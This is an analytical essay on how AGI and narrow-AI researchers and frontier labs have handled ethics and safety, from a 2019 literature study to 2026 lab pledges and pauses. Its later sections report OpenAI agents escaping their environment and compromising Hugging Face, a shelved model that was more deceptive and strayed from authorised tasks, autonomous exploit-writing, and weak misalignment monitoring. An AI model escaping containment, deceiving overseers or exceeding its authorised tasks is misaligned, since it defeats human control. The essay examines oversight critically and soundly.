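In May 2019, the sociologist searched Engineering Village, where the technical authors would probably begin a search, and PhilPapers, where the philosophers probably would. The search covered works on ethics that used the terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence". Removing duplicates and three irrelevant articles left 81 works, of which 38 were only in Engineering Village, 39 only in PhilPapers and 4 in both.

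The sociologist used discourse analysis, which involved reading the works closely, labelling passages that took an ethical position, and gradually grouping the labels into larger debates, without a preset checklist. A work counted towards a theme if at least a paragraph of it argued for the position.

Both groups treated existential risk as the central issue and thought even a small chance of extinction justified great caution. Both stressed obligations to future generations, who would never exist if AGI killed everyone. They wanted a better understanding of consciousness, because a conscious machine might be responsible for its actions and might suffer. They expected the boundary between people and machines to blur as people added machine parts to their bodies and minds.

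They disagreed about who should be in charge, and the technical authors tended to favour experts. They argued that the public had no real examples of AGI to learn from, that people have often resisted new machines out of fear for their livelihoods, and that politicians would respond to those fears with short-sighted laws. Few of them rejected democracy outright. One paper, co-written by Goertzel, proposed combining decentralised democratic government with limited "benevolent stewardship" from above. Technical authors also wanted other disciplines involved, and preferred modest grants for many groups to a single crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb.

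The philosophers were more democratic. Some pointed out that the benefits of new technology have often been shared unequally, and that a perfectly controlled AGI could serve a small group. Others doubted that anyone was an expert on a machine nobody had built, and argued that without one to test, an expert's predictions were not much better than a layperson's.

This last argument has weakened, since researchers can now run experiments on fairly general systems. But the case for democracy does not depend on it, because expertise helps people estimate a risk much more than it helps them decide whether the risk is worth taking. Even if experts could calculate the chance of catastrophe exactly, they would have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept that chance in return for cheaper goods and better medicine.

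Both the technical authors and the philosophers criticised utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good. The sociologist had predicted from Evans's work that the technical authors would judge actions by their consequences. They were also more willing than the philosophers, who worried that a clever machine would find loopholes, to give an AGI firm moral rules. The technical authors were more hopeful that an AGI could discover objective moral facts, if there are any. The philosophers feared that it might mistake an arbitrary principle for a fact and then enforce it.

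The groups probably differ less sharply than this suggests, because the sociologist assigned works to a group by database, not by the author's training. Armstrong appears in both groups. The sociologist illustrates the technical authors' doubts about democracy with a quotation from a paper Armstrong wrote with Nick Bostrom and another Oxford researcher, and the philosophers' doubts about experts with another of Armstrong's papers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, also appears in both groups. The study is therefore weak evidence that engineers want to be in charge and philosophers want to let the public decide.

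### Did anyone debate the goal?

None of the seven debates the sociologist describes is about whether to build AGI. The argument over expert and democratic control comes closest, since whoever is in charge could refuse to build it. But the writers quoted in it mostly discuss how to manage AGI, as though it were certain to arrive. The debates about rules and moral facts are about the machine's ethics.

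A few authors did question the goal. The philosopher Sander Beckers argued that the possibility of an AI suffering on an enormous scale outweighed any benefit people could expect from it. Yampolskiy repeated his objection to research that might create machines that suffer. In the study, both arguments appear under consciousness or utilitarianism, so a reader could easily miss that they are reasons not to build AGI. The sociologist also chose the seven debates as the most significant, so a minority position could be left out.

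Even so, Fitzgerald and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own reading. They wrote that most discussions either supported building AGI or did not seriously consider whether to build it, because the writers presumed that someone would build it anyway. The exceptions they cited include the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 called on researchers to abandon the technology because of the risk of catastrophe, and the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who argued in 2019 that people should not build even a safe AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found much less outright opposition to AGI than to human enhancement.

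This is odd in a literature so preoccupied with extinction. Evans argued that debate about ends faded in genetics because scientists and bioethicists displaced theologians. That explanation does not fit AGI well, since philosophers and people in neighbouring fields wrote about half of the literature and could have asked whether the goal was a good one. Many of them seem to have accepted that AGI was coming and turned to what people could still influence.

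The 81 works also cannot show what share of AGI research dealt with ethics, because the sociologist collected works on ethics and did not count the AGI papers that never mentioned it.

### What has changed since 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if deep learning could lead to AGI, the field would look very different from the one they had described. The companies that now lead the pursuit of AGI all build on deep learning. By 2023 some leading companies had become more explicit that AGI was their ultimate goal, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023).

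No later survey seems to have gone through AGI projects one by one. The nearest substitute is *Who's Involved?*, in which Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who opposes building AGI, lists nine companies that he says intend to develop AGI or superintelligence: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence. Only OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, then called Facebook, had projects among the 72 counted in 2020. The surveyors had searched Alibaba carefully and found no AGI project there. By the time of Aguirre's list, Alibaba's chief executive was saying that the company's models would bring it closer to AGI.

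The list is rough. Aguirre says that all nine companies have stated their intention explicitly, but he concedes in his entry for Anthropic that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and has not explicitly said that he wants to build it. The list also doesn't record what each company does about safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on that. According to Euronews (2025), analysts of the index's winter 2025 edition found that none of the eight firms had a testable plan for keeping control of highly capable AI.

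Researchers have since mostly counted papers instead. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from five large AI companies and six American universities. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies had a similarly small lead in the 2020 survey, but "reliability" is a broad category that includes making a chatbot more accurate, which also improves a company's product. Work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Only six of the companies' papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and nobody in either group had studied whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

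A project's silence about safety has become harder to interpret. In 2020 a silent project was often tiny and had probably done no safety work, but a large company may do such work and keep it private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which counts papers from three leading developers, warns that companies may withhold results that would help competitors, or may not bother to write them up. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and thought that competition might be part of the reason. A company's count of safety papers could therefore fall even as it does more safety research.

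In the most recent count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main machine learning, language and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on the safety of highly capable systems rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and by 2025 safety papers slightly outnumbered them. Goertzel and Pitt's complaint about neglect would be hard to defend today, at least for safety.

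Most of this research concerns how models work and how to make them behave. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), deliberate attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and alignment training made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers dealt with scheming, biological weapons, tests for dangerous abilities, or methods of controlling a model that may be misaligned. Silva found that just 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups. That figure is low partly because abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count, even though a catastrophe would harm people.

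Silva sorted the safety papers into 19 topics, and whether to build such systems is not one of them. A paper on that question would fit best under policy or strategy, which together have 27 papers, about 1% of the total. It might also be among the 313 papers on philosophical foundations that Silva classified as ethics.

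## How does the ethical record of narrow AI research compare?

AGI researchers may have neglected ethics no more than researchers who build AI for particular tasks did. But the two kinds of work raise different ethical questions, so equal care might look different in each group.

Developers of a program that looks for tumours in X-rays can list most of what might go wrong. It could miss a tumour, raise a false alarm or do worse on patients unlike those in its training data, and doctors could come to trust it too much. The developers can also measure these failures. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 patients have a tumour, and the program finds 95 of them but also flags 8% of the healthy patients. It misses 5 tumours and sends 792 healthy people for further tests. Patients, doctors and regulators can argue about whether that is acceptable, and the developers can adjust the program if it isn't.

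A general agent is a model that can use a computer and carry out whatever task it receives. A hospital could test one on the same X-rays and get the same kind of figures, but those figures would not show what the agent would do if a manager asked it to shorten the waiting list. It might find gaps in the schedule or remove patients who had not answered a letter. Its makers could test for that too, once they thought of it. But other customers will use the agent to trade shares or run a school's computers, and nobody has a complete list of such jobs.

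Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, consider this a difference in kind. A toaster's designer imagines bread and how it reacts to heat. If someone puts cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire, because the toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's mind. Deep Blue, the chess computer, was already different because its programmers could not list a good move for every position, and a list of their own moves would have made it no better at chess than they were. They gave up predicting its moves but could still predict that the moves would tend to lead to wins under the rules of chess.

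No set of rules defines good behaviour across thousands of situations, including some that no one has ever encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that designers would have to specify safe behaviour by its consequences, roughly as actions whose results do not harm people. A system can follow that specification only if it can foresee the results of its actions, which a toaster, for example, cannot do. Anyone verifying the system's safety would then have to check what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the system's maker to an engineer who has no idea whether an airplane will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. They doubt that any other kind of guarantee is possible.

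The argument partly excuses AGI researchers for being vague about harms, but not for being incautious, since someone who cannot foresee what a machine will do has more reason to hesitate before building it. Some critics go further and say that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined scope.

Many mainstream machine learning researchers also develop methods with no particular use in mind. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 15% of the papers accepted in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, were mainly about applications. A faster way to train image classifiers, for example, could help hospitals find tumours and police recognise faces. Like the maker of a general agent, the inventor of such a method cannot list all its uses.

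Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, would restrict the application rather than the method. They point out that society regulates guns but does not ask steel companies to do the regulating. This approach works if somebody adapts the method to a use and examines that use along the way. A general agent comes ready for most uses, so its maker may be the last person in a position to examine it.

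### Near-term and long-term ethics

Hanssen and Nichele also wanted to separate debates about AGI from the ethics of systems already in use. They thought that speculation about AGI, whether hopeful or frightening, damaged the public standing of ordinary AI and could distract from the need to regulate it. But they also complained that research on narrow AI often had no contribution from ethics or social science. Their case rested partly on the belief that AI would remain narrow for the near future, which the general models of the 2020s have made outdated.

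In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to a similar division. Researchers on AI and society had come to describe themselves as two camps, one concerned with present problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other with AGI and extinction. Seth Baum, who began the surveys of AGI projects, called them "presentists" and "futurists". Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that these labels conflate four separate questions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are.

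The answers don't have to go together. A biased lending program that stops families from buying homes today may leave their grandchildren poorer. If hospitals rely on a tumour detector, few of their doctors may be able to read an X-ray in twenty years. AGI is a near-term concern if companies build it within a few years. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the two camps had neglected such cases, as well as how particular sectors might look in five or ten years.

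They also thought the labels led people to argue against positions that nobody held. Oren Etzioni tried to answer Nick Bostrom by citing a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on that. The two men actually disagreed about whether work on the risks was important and feasible now.

This is a good reason not to divide AI ethics by date. It does not affect Bostrom and Yudkowsky's distinction, which depends on how many situations a system will meet, not on when it arrives.

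### The most cited papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what researchers wrote about harm before conferences required them to address it. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They recorded, sentence by sentence, every quality that the writers presented as desirable. They also graded each paper on whether it connected the work to a social need and whether it discussed possible harm. Two readers each graded the same 40% of the papers, and their grades agreed substantially.

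The researchers did not mention any possible harm in 98 of the papers, mentioned it in one and discussed it in another. The 98 included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video, even though other researchers had already studied surveillance and faked videos.

The researchers wrote little about benefits either. They named no social need in 68 papers, and they argued rigorously in only 4 that the work would help to meet one. They justified their work by its performance (96 papers), its ability to generalise (89) and its efficiency (84). None of them mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

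"Generalisation" usually means that a program does well on data it was not trained on, but researchers also used the word for programs that work across several tasks or fields. To that extent, mainstream researchers were already praising generality, whether or not they wanted AGI.

Birhane and colleagues argue that these values favour people who are already powerful. For example, researchers tended to value efficiency because it let them train larger models, and only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued using few resources. This argument about power takes more interpretation than the count of harms. The sample also consists of papers the field rewarded, and typical papers may have been different. Some researchers may have thought about harm but left it out for lack of space. Still, if 98 of the 100 most admired papers left out harm, the field can't have expected papers to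 discuss it.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this line of work to other branches of computer science, using software to identify the values in abstracts. Software can cover many more papers than six readers can, but an abstract has little room to discuss harms. When Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling, it also missed values that writers had expressed subtly.

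### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference began to require every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could flag ethical problems, but the organisers could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% effectively opted out, for example by noting that the requirement was not applicable, which the organisers allowed for work with no foreseeable application. A quarter of the theory papers did this, compared with 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues admit this is a crude measure of what people discussed. They also cite a survey in which the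 vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, nearly half had spent less than one, and only 16% had asked anyone outside for help.

The longest impact statement at the conference, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI, a company that was trying to build AGI. It was part of the paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. But the statement's main subjects were misuse, fairness and energy use, which also concern researchers on narrow AI, rather than what would follow if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI.

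The next year the organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist that asked whether researchers had discussed negative impacts and encouraged them to do so anywhere in the paper. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 33%. Most researchers who wrote one in 2020 seem to have done so because they had to.

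Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements. In 26, the researchers proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 5 they had put one into practice. In 33, they warned of malicious users, who might, for example, fake videos or develop biochemical weapons. Many left the problem to others. Some told practitioners to take care without explaining how, while others wrote that their method had only the known faults of its subfield, or left the matter to future work.

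This is sometimes reasonable. Someone who improves a method for sorting data into clusters cannot make all clustering fair in one paper. But if everyone else in the subfield says the same, nobody works on the problem.

From 2021 NeurIPS could also reject a paper on ethical grounds. When an ordinary reviewer flagged a concern, ethics reviewers joined the discussion. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds asked researchers to add something, usually more discussion or documentation. Six asked them to remove something, such as an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. All the researchers who replied were willing to make at least some changes. One team agreed to replace a disputed collection of images, which it had used only because an earlier paper had. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are not public,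 so outsiders can't tell how often ethics decided the outcome.

### Ticking the box

The NeurIPS checklist is still in use, and its guidance is sensible. Under the version printed in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), researchers should consider harms from misuse, from wrong results, and from technology that works as intended. The last category would cover jobs lost to AGI.

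Researchers can complete the checklist without discussing any of this in their papers. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that do machine learning engineering for recommendation systems, the programs that choose what to show people online. The researchers answered "No" to the question about discussing both positive and negative impacts. They explained that they had covered benefits such as productivity in more detail than risks such as unsafe changes to models or unequal effects on users. This was unusually candid, but it also shows that they could name the missing risks and submit the paper anyway. They did not list recursive self-improvement, although an agent that builds machine learning systems is a modest step toward it.

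ICML still requires an impact statement but supplies a ready-made one for work whose consequences are already familiar. This text says that the work has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), which tests AI agents on making their own software tools, still has the template's instructions to authors under the heading "Impact Statement".

The organisers of EMNLP, a conference on language technology, published the checklists for the papers accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and found that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the question about potential risks. Only 223 of 1,809 papers seem to have answered "no", so most of the 53% probably ticked "not applicable", which may be right for some technical work. But 17% of those who answered "no" left the explanation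 blank, the highest rate for any question.

Jinnath and Zhao also checked every "no" that called for an explanation, on any subject, and judged 45% of the explanations inadequate because they were empty or no more than ten words long. A short reason can be a good one, so this test probably makes some papers look worse than they are. The count of "yes" answers on risks probably makes other papers look better than they are, because some of those answers cited only a "Limitations" section about technical weaknesses.

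Requiring more statements may not help much. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reviews a clearly narrow field, where researchers wrote ethics statements too rarely and often failed to engage with the implications of their own work when they did. The review criticises the NeurIPS checklist for making ethics seem like bureaucracy. It recommends a separate required page, due a week before the conference deadline, with good examples from earlier years. That might improve the quality, but the NeurIPS statements of 2020 were also separate and compulsory, and most authors finished theirs in under two hours.

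### The machine's values and the researcher's

In 2018 Kyle Dent of the Palo Alto Research Center noticed that many recent papers on AI ethics were about teaching human values to machines. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) called this impulse admirable but thought researchers' personal responsibility for their work was a more immediate concern. Researchers risk spending years on a machine's values without asking whether its data are sound or who will suffer when it is wrong.

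Dent's examples are narrow systems that went wrong without any ill will. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's internet searches. Its creators first reported 97% accuracy, but in later seasons it predicted more than twice as much flu as official figures showed. Another program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in its data, but only because hospitals put such patients in intensive care. A hospital that relied on the program to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered those with asthma.

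The people who buy these systems often can't find such mistakes. Dent describes two researchers who sent 42 requests to public bodies in 23 American states, asking about the predictive software those bodies used. Only one body could provide information about the algorithms and how the developers had produced them. Dent therefore thinks the people who understand a system have the duty to explain its assumptions.

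The criticism fits the early AGI literature, in which "ethics" mostly meant the machine's own ethics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument suggests in reply that if designers cannot predict what a general system will do, they have to make sure it has the right goals, so work on its values is part of their personal responsibility. That seems correct but incomplete, because a researcher can give a machine excellent values without asking the people around it whether they want it.

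Dent does not press that question either. The paper's recommendations on data, accuracy, safeguards and the number of people affected are all about how to build a system well. Dent leaves readers to decide whether they are comfortable building smart weapons.

### The five signs in both groups

Neither AGI researchers nor narrow AI researchers are clearly better at naming harms. In the 2020 survey, 42% of AGI projects at least acknowledged safety issues, while a third of 2021 NeurIPS papers had an impact statement. These figures are hard to compare because a project has years of publications and interviews in which to mention a danger, while a paper has a few pages. AGI researchers have tended to name larger harms, and narrow AI researchers more familiar ones, such as bias and loss of privacy, which other people can check.

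For the same reason, researchers find the harms of narrow AI easier to study. A later study exposed the errors of Google Flu Trends by comparing its estimates with official counts of flu. No such record exists for AGI. Even so, most mainstream researchers leave this work to specialists. Only 4% of the NeurIPS papers of 2020 had the social aspects of machine learning as their main subject, whereas a quarter of AGI projects in the survey had a dedicated safety effort. This division of labour is normal in engineering. Most people at a car company, for example, do not run crash tests. But it fails if the designers ignore the results, and many seem to, since few NeurIPS authors put a remedy into practice.

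Outsiders have placed more limits on narrow AI than its researchers have placed on themselves. Ethics reviewers can object to a paper, but by then the researchers have done the work, and a company can release a product without publishing anything. Regulators can go further. After a driver died in 2016 while using a Tesla's driver-assistance system in conditions it was not designed for, two US government agencies investigated. One found no safety defect, but the other concluded that the automatic controls had played a major role because the car had let the driver use them in those conditions. There are no good figures on voluntary restraint among either narrow AI or AGI researchers, because a researcher who decides against a project rarely publishes a paper about it.

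Birhane and colleagues found that in the most cited machine learning papers, researchers seldom explained why an application was worth pursuing or criticised anyone else's goals. Yet the goal of a narrow project should be easier to question than AGI. A team that stops predicting attractiveness from photographs can apply its method to something else, whereas an AGI researcher who rejects AGI gives up a life's work. AGI researchers have at least had to defend their aim in public, because so many people find it alarming.

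Narrow AI researchers and AGI researchers have both given the people affected very little say. None of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read considered whether people had consented to the use of their pictures as data. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS are experts, as the members of Yampolskiy and Fox's proposed boards would have been. But people harmed by a narrow system have other remedies. In one of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's examples, a rejected mortgage applicant sues a bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its program never sees an applicant's race, but a test with equally qualified applicants shows that it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones, perhaps because it uses their addresses. The applicant can show a court an injury caused by the bank's decision, whereas someone who objects to the risk of AGI has no injury to show until it is too late.

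The two groups overlap, which weakens these comparisons. DeepMind, which already had an AGI project, contributed to at least 76 of the NeurIPS papers of 2020, and about a third of all the papers had both academic and company authors. Among the most cited papers, the share with authors from the largest technology companies rose from 13% in 2008 and 2009 to 47% in 2018 and 2019. The mainstream record is therefore partly the record of companies that pursue AGI. Ashurst and colleagues compared universities with industry and found only small differences, with 11% of purely academic papers opting out of an impact statement and 7% of purely corporate ones. They did not separate companies pursuing AGI from the rest, so their figures can't show whether that goal makes researchers more or less careful.

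## What have the companies building AGI promised, and have they kept to it?

Frontier labs have made promises about their own conduct that no conference has asked researchers to make, and a few of those promises could have stopped work on AGI. The labs have since dropped or qualified most of them. But in 2026, some labs held back finished models and paused work at their own expense.

### OpenAI's Charter and the 2026 principles

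In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to step aside for a careful rival. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. For example, if OpenAI's leaders thought a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI by the end of 2028, they would have to halt their own project and work on the rival's.

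OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Few companies in any industry have offered to give up as much. But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. If it stays ahead of other labs, it will never have to step aside.

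Euronews compared the Charter with the principles that Altman published in April 2026 and found that the new document does not mention stepping aside. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company has not openly withdrawn the promise. Altman wrote in the new principles that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he did not mention this change.

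He may have a good reason to want the clause gone. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that no one has the ring. If two leading labs joined forces, as the Charter envisages, a single project would have the ring. Someone who objects to the clause on these grounds could say so openly.

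The new principles come closest to a commitment to stop when Altman says he expects "periods" in which OpenAI will have to solve serious problems with governments and other AGI projects "before proceeding further with our work". But Altman only predicts these pauses, and he does not say who would decide that one had begun.

OpenAI's more detailed commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for dangerous abilities and on the safeguards they need. Under it, the company identifies and studies harms and can block a release. But experts who reviewed the policy for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that it allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that the company's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

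Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI cut its official mission statement to one sentence in 2024 and removed the mention of safety. That alone shows little, since a company can stop mentioning safety in its mission statement and still keep its safety staff.

### Google DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on it or what it discussed, as Hern (2017) reported in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* DeepMind's founders also spent years asking for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to Olson (2021) in The Wall Street Journal. An ethics board that could refuse permission would have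 seriously limited the company's conduct, but outsiders had no way to learn whether this one had ever refused anything, so it could not reassure them.

DeepMind's published research is much more substantial. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) divide the severe harms of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. The paper concentrates on technical remedies for misuse and misalignment. It is detailed, but it covers how to build AGI safely, not whether to build it, and it leaves aside most of AGI's possible effects on jobs and the distribution of power.

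Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. The latest version covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. They also could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. Outsiders still don't know this, twelve years after the promise of an ethics board.

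### Anthropic's scaling policy

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants "a race to the top on safety". It hopes to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others start to compete on safety.

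Anthropic's rivals at first copied its precautions. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. The company promised to pause training if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published their own frameworks in the following years.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this unilateral commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That seems too harsh on Anthropic, because OpenAI had already written its own exception for competitors in 2025. But if labs copy each other's precautions, Anthropic's change could still lead others to weaken theirs.

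Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, interpreted the change as a sign to customers that Anthropic was "open for business". She also criticized the original policy, because she thinks Anthropic always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harms its chatbot, Claude, could already cause, such as ordinary errors. Criminals have used Claude to commit fraud and to steal Mexican government data.

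Anthropic has continued to ask for restraint by everyone at once. In June 2026 two of its staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. Fortune (2026) described them as urging an industry-wide pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's more cautious account, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

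Suppose three labs each promise to pause if the other two do. Each can keep training new models without breaking its promise, because its rivals haven't paused either. Such promises have some value, because a company that has publicly endorsed a verified pause will find it awkward to oppose a treaty that requires one, but they have no effect until somebody else organises that treaty.

Judged by the five signs of engagement, Anthropic is strong at naming and studying harms. It told investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to questioning the goal in September, when he wrote that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Since February, however, its scaling policy has not required the company to stop on its own.

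### Microsoft and DeepSeek

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that lacks permission to open a customer's file would have to report failure, even if it knew another way in.

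This addresses a specific harm, loss of control, and Microsoft would have to accept a worse product, because its agents would give up more often. But the rules describe how a model should behave once Microsoft has built it. They would not stop the company from building superintelligence, and even if a model accepts shutdown, someone must be willing to shut it down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can say yet whether the company will keep to it.

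DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, gives its aim as "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity." This is an intellectual goal, like those of many projects in the 2020 survey, and it shows none of the five signs. DeepSeek has published no safety framework. The Future of Life Institute recommends that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, stop leaving safety to regulation. A reviewer called this approach "complete passivity". The criticism is fair, but companies can rewrite their own safety policies, so a government that can refuse permission may be a firmer check.

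### Models held back, and a pause

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore real, though withholding the model was also good publicity for Anthropic.

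In June Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic had chosen the April restriction itself, and had also decided for itself that the new safeguards were good enough. The government could overrule the decision about the safeguards because it had legal power over exports.

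Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped from their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may be the pause that OpenAI dates to September. The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra around the time of the article, or from revealing that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics.

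Still, OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for Anthropic or a Chinese lab to do the same, and it remains one of the leading labs. This weakens the case for making every pause conditional on competitors pausing too, but doesn't refute it, because a lab can recover more easily from a short pause than from a year-long one.

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is good evidence that a lab will sometimes apply its own standards when doing so costs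 it money, although OpenAI both wrote the standards and judged the results.

The decisions about Mythos and GPT-6.1 both concerned release. Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the company can still use it to build the next model, and an agent can escape before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside experts had finished testing its models only after a period of broad internal use, which is late for a model that might act against its developers.

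### Keeping limits on military use

From 2024 to 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept two limits, on domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company kept to both limits and lost the contract as a result.

Anthropic has found it harder to know whether customers respect its limits. Interviewers later pressed Amodei about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision. He may be reading the rule accurately, but a rule that only requires a person to make the final decision lets that person approve a machine's recommendation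 in seconds, without the time or information to question it, much as Wiener feared in 1960.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's scaling policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

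METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

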